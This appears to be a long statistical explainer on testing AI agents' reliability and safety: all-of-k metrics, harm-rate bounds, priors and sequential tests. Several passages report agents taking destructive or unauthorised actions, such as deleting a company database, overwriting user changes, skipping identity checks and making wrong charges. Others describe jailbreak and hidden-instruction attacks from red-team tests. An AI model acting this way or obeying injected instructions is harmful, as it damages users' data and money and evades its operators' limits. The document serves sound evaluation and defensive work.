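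Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completed tasks, and its single-run success rose to 60.8%. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the model before and after this training, the difference in any-of-5 success was no longer statistically significant and any-of-20 success was almost identical, but all-of-k success improved. The training seems mostly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already do. Measuring only any-of-k success would have missed most of that gain.

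### When a low score reflects inability

All-of-k success depends on both how capable an agent is and how consistent it is, so a low value doesn't show which is lacking. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) illustrates this with 97 tasks in industrial quality control, where an early check determines whether a later analysis is valid. For instance, an engineer shouldn't calculate how well a process can meet its specifications until control charts show that the process is stable. Depending on the data, the correct response is to continue, stop or switch to another analysis.

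Thirteen models attempted each task three times. Their any-of-3 success ranged from 23% to 37%, and their all-of-3 success from 10% to 29%. On the 18 tasks that required a diversion, all-of-3 success was zero for 11 models, and the best model succeeded all three times on 2 tasks.

Those zeros reflect quite consistent failure, not erratic behaviour. Only 6 of the 234 first attempts at the diversion tasks followed the correct route to the end, and in 216 the agent calculated the invalid figures after the control charts had ruled them out.

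The scores also depend on a strict grader, which counted a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent left the result out of its report. Experts reviewed a sample of 32 failures on decisions where the agent should have stopped or diverted. In 17, the report drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action that the evidence had ruled out. In the other 15, the report withheld the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative. A grader that judged only the reports would have passed some of those 15 runs.

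An all-of-k score depends on the instructions as well as on the model and scaffold. When the instructions stated that justified stopping counted as completing the job, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on decisions to stop or divert rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%.

### Princeton's measure of consistency

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tried to measure steadiness separately from ability. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task, using the 26 checked airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and work with files. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. For each task they took the observed success rate p and calculated

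outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

and then averaged over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. With p as the true probability, two independent runs have the same outcome with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the formula is twice that probability minus 1. (An earlier preprint stated the calculation incorrectly.)

An agent that fails every run of every task has an outcome consistency of 1 and an all-of-k success of 0. Rabanser and colleagues defend separating consistency from success by arguing that an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks is much easier to manage than one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task. This is a good argument when a company is choosing which jobs to hand over. But the separation also means that outcome consistency can't replace all-of-k success, so a tester should report both.

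With only five runs, the formula slightly overstates agents' consistency, for the same reason that the plug-in estimator is biased. A task with a true success probability of one half should score 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2.

The study found low outcome consistency in all the models, and Princeton University's *Key Findings* describes the gap between any-of-k and all-of-k success as substantial for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task. The formula for outcome consistency could also explain the pattern, because it favors models with low success rates. An agent with a 10% overall success rate can't score below 0.64, however its successes are spread across tasks, while one with a 60% success rate can score as low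 as 0.04. Comparing models with similar success rates would be a fairer test of Rabanser and colleagues' explanation.

The overall reliability score is the mean of consistency, robustness to changes in conditions, and predictability (how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results). The score leaves out safety because an average would hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent scored 0.80 on each of the three parts and 1.00 on safety, and an update then made it commit a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks. A four-part average would fall only from 0.850 to 0.8475, which could be mistaken for noise. Rabanser and colleagues instead report safety separately and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard constraint.

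Their safety scores come from a language model that checks the record of each run for broken rules, such as unauthorised changes or incorrect payments. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on the airline tasks. A run can complete its task and still break a rule, for example when an agent skips an identity check because the caller volunteered a booking number. A run can also fail harmlessly, when the agent gives up without changing anything. To measure harm with repeated runs, a tester has to replace "succeeds" in the definition with "contains no destructive action", which requires much larger values of k.

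## Choosing k when the failure is a destructive action

To measure harm instead of success, let p_i again stand for the harm rate of scenario i. If runs are independent, k runs of that scenario all avoid destructive actions with probability (1 − p_i)^k. All-of-k safety is the average over scenarios:

all-of-k safety = [(1 − p_1)^k + (1 − p_2)^k + … + (1 − p_S)^k] / S

Testers can estimate the chance that an agent takes no destructive action in k runs by counting combinations of recorded runs, as they do for the chance that it succeeds in all k. This method needs at least k recorded runs, and the values of k that matter are often in the thousands. The two measures can also rank agents differently, so an agent that ranks high on success can rank low on safety.

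### Successful runs and safe runs

Most failed runs destroy nothing, and a run that completes its task can still do damage. If the agent fixes the login test but also drops a table that another program needs, a grader that only reruns the test will record a success.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports two scores for a test in which models must finish a task without overwriting changes that the testers have planted as the user's own. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both score 0.44 for finishing correctly without overwriting anything. For avoiding overwrites alone, GPT-5.5 scores 0.88 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.83. The newer model therefore overwrote the planted changes about 40% more often (0.17 against 0.12), even though the combined scores are equal. Although the test was designed to provoke overwriting, nearly four fifths of GPT-5.5's failures on the combined score involved no overwriting.

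With larger differences, the order of two agents can reverse. Suppose that each of these invented agents has the same rates in every scenario:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 70% |
| Harm rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| All-of-8 success | 43.0% | 5.8% |
| All-of-1,000 safety | 36.8% | 99.0% |

*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) measured all-of-5 safety on 110 ordinary office requests, such as scheduling a meeting or tidying up files. Each request could be done in a careless way that would harm somebody. Harm included leaked secrets and unauthorised changes as well as destroyed data. A run counted as safe if the agent stopped to ask the user.

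| Model | All-of-5 safety | Any-of-5 safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% | not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.3% | not stated |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.1% | 51.8% |

Any-of-5 safety, which requires only one safe run in five, ranks DeepSeek V4-Pro ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash. DeepSeek was unsafe in all five runs on 53 tasks, compared with 59 for Gemini, but it was safe in all five on only 10, compared with 26 for Gemini. Its lead comes from tasks on which it was sometimes safe, which is of little use to someone who needs an agent to be safe every night.

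These rates are conditional on the choice of tasks. The researchers wrote the initial tasks so that GPT-5.6 Sol would act unsafely in two runs out of three, then used models to generate variations. Five runs per task are enough to see differences when harm is that common.

### What a small k can miss

Most published values of k are small. *WRIT* (2026) uses four runs per task, the original τ-bench results go up to eight, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used ten. These are reasonable choices for task success, where failures are frequent. The table shows all-of-k safety for three much lower failure rates, assuming that every scenario has the same rate:

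| k | Harm rate 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.2% | 99.92% | 99.999% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 36.8% | 99.0% |

In the running example, where the harm rate is 1 in 10,000, all-of-k safety is 99.92% at k = 8 and falls to one half only near k = 6,900. Hardly any test could distinguish 99.92% from 100%. A test of 200 scenarios with eight runs each has 1,600 runs, and about 85% of such tests would contain no harmful run and so show perfect all-of-8 safety. About 98% would show the same result for an agent ten times safer.

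When kp_i is small in every scenario, (1 − p_i)^k is close to 1 − kp_i, so all-of-k safety is roughly 1 minus k times the average harm rate. It then adds no information beyond that rate. A larger k makes the consequences of a given rate easier to see, but learning more about the rate itself requires more runs or better-chosen ones.

### Choosing k from exposure and tolerance

A sensible k is the number of runs someone will make in a period they care about. For a nightly job over a year, k is 365. For a firm with 40 developers who each start 25 runs a week, k is 1,000 over a week, and for the fleet in the running example, k is a million over a day.

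The other choice is δ, the largest acceptable chance of any destructive action in those k runs. The chance of at least one harmful run can't exceed the expected number of harmful runs, which is kp. So a harm rate of δ/k or less is always enough, even if the runs aren't independent. If they are independent, the exact requirement is

1 − (1 − p)^k ≤ δ, or p ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/k)

For small δ, the right-hand side is almost exactly δ/k. With k = 1,000 and δ = 1%, the right-hand side is 0.00001005 and δ/k is 0.00001.

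The firm with 40 developers therefore needs a harm rate of about 1 in 100,000 to keep the chance of a loss in any one week below 1%. If n runs produce no destructive actions, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is this low takes about 300,000 runs with no destructive actions. In general, showing that the chance of a loss over k runs is below δ takes about 3k/δ such runs, or 300 times k when δ is 1%.

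| Exposure | k | Harm rate needed for δ = 1% | Clean test runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nightly job, one year | 365 | 1 in 36,500 | 110,000 |
| 40 developers, one week | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| One user, ten runs a day, one year | 3,650 | 1 in 365,000 | 1.1 million |
| The whole fleet, one day | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

A tolerance means little without a stated period. If the firm accepts a 1% chance of a loss every week, it accepts a 41% chance over a year. The right δ depends on how much damage a loss would do. A firm that can restore any file from an hourly backup might tolerate 10% a year, while a firm whose only copy of its customer database is one the agent could delete might not tolerate 0.1%.

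A vendor also can't simply adopt the risk tolerance of its individual customers. If 10,000 firms each face a 1% chance of losing data this week, about 100 will lose it. At that scale, a more useful target is the number of incidents the vendor can repair. A vendor that can handle an average of ten losses a day across a million daily runs needs a harm rate of at most 1 in 100,000, the same as the firm with 40 developers.

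The chance of avoiding harm depends on the number of runs and on whether they repeat one scenario. All-of-k safety assumes that each user repeats one scenario k times, which fits the nightly job. A fleet meets a new mixture of scenarios every day, so its chance of k safe runs is (1 − p)^k, where p is the average harm rate. In the concentrated version of the running example, all-of-10,000 safety is 99.9%, because 999 of every 1,000 users with a fixed job never lose anything. But if 10,000 runs each draw a fresh scenario, the chance that all of them are safe is only 36.8%. Differences between scenarios raise all-of-k safety above (1 − p)^k, just as they raise all-of-k success, so a fleet operator who used the published all-of-k figure would be too optimistic.

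### Extrapolating to k larger than m

A tester with 50 or 100 runs per scenario can't estimate the chance that 1,000 runs are all safe by counting combinations. The plug-in estimator can be computed for any k, but it gives a scenario with no observed harmful runs a 100% chance of staying safe. The usual remedy is to assume that the scenarios' rates of harmful runs follow a smooth distribution and estimate its shape from all the scenarios' results.

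The standard choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the curve piles up near zero, as one would expect if most scenarios are nearly safe. The tester records the number of harmful runs in each scenario, then finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. This allows for chance: a scenario with no harm in 100 runs might have a rate of zero or of 1 in 500. The predicted all-of-k safety is the product

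β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

For large k, this is close to C × k^(−α), where C is a constant that depends on α and β. It falls much more slowly than the exponential decline under a single shared rate, because the scenarios still without harm after many runs are increasingly those with low harm rates. For example, α = 0.1 and β = 9.9 give a mean harm rate of 1%. All-of-100 safety is then 78%, and all-of-10,000 safety is still 50%. If every scenario had a harm rate of exactly 1%, those figures would be 37% and practically zero.

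Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested a version of this method on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help it should refuse. They used 159 harmful requests, three attack methods and two older models. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests on which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed, which is 1 minus all-of-1,000 safety. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in estimator.

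They also ran the calculation in reverse to predict how many attempts would bring the success share to 95%. For one attack, the prediction was 466 attempts and the true number was 484. For another, the prediction was 382 and the true number was 320. A firm could use the same calculation to estimate how long it can use an agent before the chance of harm reaches δ.

The ranking of two attacks by success rate sometimes changed with the number of attempts. An attack that randomly changed spelling and capitalization was less successful than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but more successful by the fifteenth. The safety ranking of two agents can change in the same way, so a ranking at k = 8 may not hold at k = 1,000.

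All-of-k safety depends mostly on scenarios with harm rates near 1/k. Scenarios with much higher rates contribute almost nothing to the average, and those with much lower rates contribute almost their full share. For k = 1,000, the scenarios that matter most have harm rates around 1 in 1,000. Ten runs of such a scenario show harm only about 1% of the time, so a ten-run test provides little information about the scenarios that most affect the prediction.

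Suppose a tester runs 200 scenarios 100 times each, and 180 of them show no harm. If those 180 are truly harmless, all-of-100,000 safety is about 90%. If each instead has a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, all-of-100,000 safety is only about 33%, yet there is still an 84% chance that all 180 would show no harm in the test. The two cases are therefore hard to tell apart from the test data. A fitted beta curve still gives a single answer, because its formula ties the shape near zero to the scenarios where harm did occur. The curve also can't include a group of scenarios with a rate of exactly zero, so its predicted safety always falls towards zero as k grows. If no scenario shows any harm, the best fit puts every rate at zero and predicts perfect safety for any k, so the method is useless for the agents that look safest.

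In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the fitted curve may not match the true distribution, and that even unlimited runs of the same problems wouldn't remove the resulting error. Their predictions beat earlier methods on mathematics, programming and jailbreak data. But the data contained 10,000 attempts per problem, so they couldn't check how well the method handled rates below 1 in 10,000. Feng and colleagues' test was easier in another respect. Attacks had succeeded on between 72% and 100% of requests by the thousandth attempt, so even 100 attempts per request produced plenty of successes to fit, while a tester measuring destructive actions may have only two or three.

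An extrapolation also applies only to the mixture of scenarios in the test. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, changing the tasks or the agent can change the distribution of rates, and more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative set of tasks. Extrapolating from m = 100 to k = 1,000 may be reasonable when harm has occurred in many scenarios, but the result of extrapolating from m = 10 to k = 100,000 depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

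### OpenAI's worst-case defender success rate

OpenAI already publishes an all-of-n safety measure for deliberate attacks, with harmful assistance as the failure. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a "worst-case defender success rate" from a jailbreak test in which an automated attacker talks to the model over several turns and adapts to its answers. Under the definition in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model facing a budget of n attacks passes only if it gives no unsafe assistance in any of them.

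The same card includes results closer to destructive actions. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read while coding or using a computer. The attacks' goals included destroying data. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so their all-of-15 safety was 91.5% and 73.0%.

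In these tests, n is the number of attempts an attacker gets. An attacker looks for the model's weakest point and can learn from each refusal, so the chance of success may rise from one attempt to the next. A user who runs the same job every night isn't trying to cause a failure, so the failure rate under attack is probably far higher than in ordinary use. That rate also doesn't show how often agents face such attacks. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so without anyone trying to deceive it, so resistance to attack doesn't rule out accidents.

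The beta method assumes that attempts are independent draws with a fixed probability. Adaptive attacks also break this assumption, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude them. Still, a single constant rate can overstate how fast risk grows under attack. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts at a constant 4.7% would have succeeded 38% of the time with ten and 99% with a hundred. One likely explanation is that some targets were much harder to attack than others.

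Grader errors also matter more when n is large. If the grader wrongly marks 1 safe run in 100 as harmful, a perfectly safe model would score about 90% at n = 10 and 37% at n = 100. OpenAI similarly expects its measure to vary more at high attacker budgets, because the grader as well as the model has to perform correctly in every attempt. For comparison, the automated judge in BARC-Bench agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of the runs they checked.

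### What to report beside k

Testers should report an all-of-k figure with S, m and the reason for choosing k. If k is larger than m, they should also state that the figure is an extrapolation, name the distribution it assumes, and preferably give the result under at least one other plausible distribution.

A report should give task success alongside the safety score, because an agent that does nothing scores as safe. Li and colleagues divide runs into safe completions, deferrals (where the agent stops and asks) and unsafe runs, which is better still because it separates careful work from inactivity.

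The most useful addition to the published percentage is the number of unsafe runs in each task. GPT-6 Astra's all-of-5 safety of 72.7% means that 30 of the 110 tasks had at least one unsafe run. The total could be as low as 30 unsafe runs, if each of those tasks had one, or as high as 150, if all five runs of each were unsafe. The overall rate of unsafe runs could therefore be anywhere from 5.5% to 27.3%.

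If a model plays the user, the scenario's description should include who that user is. In small tests, *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) found pass rates of 50% and 100% on the same task with different simulated personalities. Combining runs across personalities would hide this difference, which matters to an impatient customer.

Suppose a tester runs 200 scenarios 50 times each and reports that 197 had no harmful runs, two had one each, and one had twelve. From these counts, readers can calculate that the harm rate was 0.14%, all-of-10 safety was about 99.3%, and all-of-50 safety was 98.5%. They can also see that one scenario produced twelve of the fourteen harmful runs. A firm whose nightly job resembles that scenario shouldn't use the agent for that job, whatever the averages are.

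## What a test with no failures shows, and how many runs a bound needs

The 95% upper bound of about 3/n after n clean runs comes from the chance of a clean test, (1 − p)^n. The bound is the harm rate at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The last step uses ln(0.05) = −2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 patients (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). The exact formula is better for smaller samples. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 trials without failure and 5.8% after 50, where the rule gives 15% and 6%. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance that the true rate is above its upper end, so the upper end is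 about 3.7/n. Reports should state whether their bound is one-sided or two-sided.

| Upper bound on the harm rate | Clean runs needed, 95% confidence | Clean runs needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

A bound ten times lower takes ten times as many runs, while moving from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared the sizes of eight public test suites with the number of runs such bounds require. The largest suite had 2,100 items, so even a result with no failures would bound the harm rate only at about 1 in 700. Seven of the eight were large enough for a bound of 1 in 100.

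An agent needs a harm rate far below the bound to have a good chance of passing. In a test of 29,956 runs, an agent with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 passes 5% of the time, as intended. An agent with a third of that harm rate passes only 37% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an agent needs a harm rate of about 1 in 584,000.

### Bounds when some runs are harmful

The same reasoning works after x harmful runs. The exact upper bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the rate at which x or fewer harmful runs would occur only 5% of the time:

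sum over i from 0 to x of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

When n is large and p is small, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same bound with less work. The bound is λ/n, where λ is the expected number of harmful runs and solves e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^x/x!) = 0.05.

| Harmful runs seen | 95% bound | 99% bound | Total runs for a 95% bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 4.61/n | 30,000 |
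| 1 | 4.74/n | 6.64/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 8.41/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 13.11/n | 105,100 |

With one harmful run in 20, the exact bound is 21.6% and the Poisson bound is 23.7%. With one in 1,000, both are 0.47%.

Allowing a few harmful runs makes a test longer, but good agents are more likely to pass it. The agent with a harm rate of 1 in 30,000, which passes the zero-failure test 37% of the time, passes a test that allows up to five harmful runs in 105,100 about 86% of the time. The tester has to set the number of runs and the number of harmful runs allowed before testing starts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues warn in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) that a rule chosen after seeing results needs its own calculation of the error rate.

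### Why the usual error bars fail near zero

The textbook interval takes the observed rate p̂ and relies on the normal distribution:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

If no run is harmful, the 95% normal-approximation interval has zero width. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, the interval runs from −1 to 3 in 10,000. The lower end is impossible because a rate can't be negative, and the upper end is too low, since the exact two-sided method gives 5.6 in 10,000.

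Suppose many developers each run the invented agent 1,000 times, and its true harm rate is 1 in 10,000. About 90% of them see no harm and get the zero-width interval, which excludes the true rate, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate less than 10% of the time.

Adding runs doesn't steadily fix the problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta calculated in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001) that for a true rate of 0.5%, the 95% interval contains that rate 94.5% of the time with 591 runs but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop occurs because about 15% of tests have exactly one failure, and the interval from such a test just reaches 0.5% with 591 runs but falls just short with 592.

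Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found similar problems on small AI benchmarks. Like Brown and colleagues, they recommend the Wilson interval (an improved normal approximation) or a Bayesian interval. Both papers consider Clopper–Pearson too cautious, because its true error rate is often well below the stated one. This caution is useful for safety claims, because the error rate of a 95% Clopper–Pearson bound never exceeds the stated 5%. The one-sided 95% Wilson bound after n runs with no failures is about 2.7/n, and an agent with a failure rate just above that would produce a clean test 6.7% of the time.

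### Bayesian bounds and the choice of prior

A Bayesian tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which harm rates seem plausible before the test. The tester uses the results to update the prior to a posterior distribution, and can then say that the rate is below the bound with 95% probability. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and x of n runs are harmful, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters α + x and β + n − x.

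The uniform prior, with α = β = 1, treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After a test with no failures, it gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is close to the rule of three's 3/n. The Jeffreys prior, with α = β = 0.5, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives a bound of about 1.92/n. If the previous model's harm rate was 1 in 10,000, a developer might instead choose a prior with that mean, such as α = 1 and β = 9,999.

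| Prior | 95% bound after 1,000 clean runs | Mean rate after 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.299% | 0.100% |
| Jeffreys | 0.192% | 0.050% |
| Based on the previous model | 0.027% | 0.009% |

One of the first two priors gives a bound 36% lower than the other, although both are meant to add no information. After five harmful runs the gap would be only about 6%, because the data would outweigh either prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, therefore reject the idea of an objective prior for tests with no failures. They note that these symmetric priors put half their probability on rates above 50%, which hardly anyone would believe about a rare event.

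One recommendation is to use a prior based on real knowledge. For example, suppose an established medical contrast agent causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%, but a prior centred on the established agent's rate gives 0.11%.

A bound this low may come largely from the prior. In the table, the prior based on the previous model gave a bound of 0.030% before the test, and 1,000 clean runs lowered it only to 0.027%. If the new model behaves differently from the previous one, the low bound is unjustified. A report should show the bounds from before and after the test side by side.

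An upper bound also makes a poor estimate in later calculations. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the supposedly cautious rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gives about a 2% chance that she had the disorder, while using the posterior mean gives about 5%.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, argue that users care less about a bound than about whether the next runs will be safe. Under a uniform prior on the harm rate, the chance that the next m runs are clean after n clean runs is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The firm with 40 developers and 1,000 runs a week would need about 99,000 clean test runs for a 99% chance of a harmless week, or about 49,000 under a Jeffreys prior. Both figures are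 below the 300,000 calculated earlier because this method averages over the possible harm rates instead of requiring 95% confidence that the weekly risk is below 1%.

### Comparing two models

A developer may want to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the old one. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test and 80% power, the usual formula is

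runs of each model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)] / (p_1 − p_2)²

where p_1 and p_2 are the two models' harm rates.

| Harm rates to distinguish | Runs of each model |
|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 |
| 2 and 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1.2 and 1 in 10,000 | 4.3 million |
| 2 and 1 in a million | 23.5 million |

Comparing two models whose harm rates differ by a factor of two takes about 47 harmful runs from one and 24 from the other, however rare harm is. This requires far more runs than bounding one model's rate. Kaur calculates that a test of 520 prompts with no failures can bound a harm rate below 1%, but that a test of this size has only a 22.6% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

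Two models with very few harmful runs can be compared exactly. If the models are equally safe and are run equally often, each harmful run is equally likely to come from either. With five harmful runs in total, all five would come from the same model 6.3% of the time by chance. So if one model has no harmful runs, the other needs at least six for the difference to meet the conventional 5% standard.

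Testing both models on the same scenarios can help if the same scenarios are dangerous for both. Suppose all the harm occurs in one scenario in 1,000, where one model causes harm in 20% of runs and the other in 10%. Pairing the runs by scenario only reduces the requirement from 235,000 runs per model to about 204,000.

Kaur also shows that whether a clean test or one harmful run is stronger evidence depends on the rates being compared. With 520 runs and possible rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, a clean test favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.03, while one harmful run favours the higher rate by a factor of almost 2. With possible rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean test favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. One harmful run also favours the lower rate, by a factor of nearly 7, because an agent with a 1% rate should have produced about five harmful runs.

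### Clean streaks and fixes

These calculations assume that the tester didn't keep going until the results looked good. Any agent with a harm rate below 100% will eventually produce a clean streak of any length. An agent with a harm rate of 2 in 10,000 needs about two million runs, on average, to produce 29,956 clean runs in a row, which would take two days for a fleet doing a million runs a day. That streak would seem to show a harm rate of at most 1 in 10,000. Restarting a failed test can mislead in the same way. An agent with a 5% chance of passing each time has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

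Developers often change the agent after a failure, perhaps by adding an instruction, and then resume the test. If the agent fails at run 20,000 and the changed agent then completes 10,000 clean runs, it is wrong to claim 30,000 clean runs. That total leaves out the failure, and most of the runs tested the agent before the change.

Littlewood and Wright show that repeating the original test after a failure and repair can be too lenient. They considered protection software for a nuclear reactor, which had to be shown with 99% confidence to have a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Under a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 clean trials, or 6,635 trials in total if one fails. After a failure on trial 1,000 and a repair, they would require 5,635 further clean trials, more than in the original test, because an early failure suggests poor development work. After a failure on trial 4,602, they would require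 only 2,033 more.

That reduction assumes that the repair leaves the rest of the software no worse. This is harder to believe of a language model, because the new instructions in Peng and colleagues' tests helped GPT-6 Astra with some decisions and hurt it with others. A careful tester would therefore require at least the full original test of the changed agent, and a longer one after an early failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes even stricter priors, under which no amount of failure-free running restores the required confidence after any failure.

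### Tests that stay valid under early stopping

An ordinary interval is valid only at a number of runs chosen in advance, as *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Testers have good reasons to look at results before a test ends, since a million runs are expensive. Suppose a tester recalculates the exact 95% upper bound after every run and stops once it falls to 1 in 10,000. The tester can first stop after 29,956 runs if none were harmful, then after about 47,400 if one was, and so on. An agent with a harm rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing at the first of these points, but about a 13% chance of passing at one of the first six.

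One remedy is to divide the 5% among a few planned checks. The tester could allow a 2.5% chance of error at a first check that passes only if there are no harmful runs, 1.25% at a later check that allows one, and 1.25% at a last check that allows two. The total chance of error can't exceed the sum, which is 5%.

Another remedy, which *CELEUS* (2026) uses to evaluate language models, is to treat the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the claim that the harm rate is 1 in 10,000 or more. The odds are set so that the tester does not profit on average if the claim is true, which means the chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20. The tester can stop at any time and reject the claim if the money has reached £20.

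Staking everything on a clean run multiplies the money by 1/(1 − 0.0001) each time, so £1 grows to £20 after 29,956 clean runs. The rule of three gives about the same number, but in this bet one harmful run loses everything. With a smaller stake that leaves a tenth of the money after a harmful run, the test takes about 33,300 clean runs, plus about 25,600 more for each harmful run.

| Harmful runs so far | One test, fixed in advance | Three planned checks | Betting test |
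|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 36,900 | 33,300 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 63,900 | 58,900 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 81,300 | 84,500 |

The table shows the total runs needed to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. In the "one test" column, the tester must choose one row before starting. The betting test can continue after any number of harmful runs.

Some sequential methods are poorly suited to rare events. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. The method is valid, but it was built for quantities that aren't close to zero. Its margin allows for outcomes as variable as coin tosses and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs. After 30,000 runs with no failures, its upper bound on the failure rate would still be 2%, and lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000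 would take about 2.4 billion runs with no failures.

### Assumptions behind the bounds

The runs have to be independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider failures that come in clusters. If each harmful run had a 90% chance of being followed by another, 30,000 clean runs would support a bound of only about 1 in 1,000. Repeated runs of one scenario are also dependent when the tester wants the overall rate across scenarios.

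The test scenarios have to occur as they would in deployment. Kaur notes that without some link between the test and deployment, a test in which the agent does no harm places no limit on the deployed agent's harm rate. The bound also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress between attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that must pass four stages to complete a dangerous task, and that fails ten test attempts at each stage. If every failure in use sends the agent back to the start, these results bound the chance of completing the task at 1% for up to 169 attempts, with 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress, the bound holds for only 10 attempts.

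The 3/n bound assumes that the grader recognises every destructive action. If the grader misses half of them at random, the bound after a test with no recorded failures is 6/n.

Finally, the bound covers only the agent that the developer tested. If the developer completes 30,000 clean runs and then replaces the model, changes its instructions or gives it a new deletion tool, the bound of 1 in 10,000 may not hold for the new agent. To apply it, the developer needs evidence that the change didn't raise the harm rate.

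## Dividing a test budget between more scenarios and more repeated runs

Suppose two coding agents each destroy data in 0.2% of runs. Agent A has that harm rate in every scenario. Agent B always destroys data in one scenario out of 500 and never does in the others. A developer who can afford 5,000 runs could spend them in either of these ways:

| Test | Chance of missing agent A's harm | Chance of missing agent B's harm |
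|---|---|---|
| 50 scenarios, 100 runs each | 0.0045% | 90% |
| 5,000 scenarios, one run each | 0.0045% | 0.0045% |

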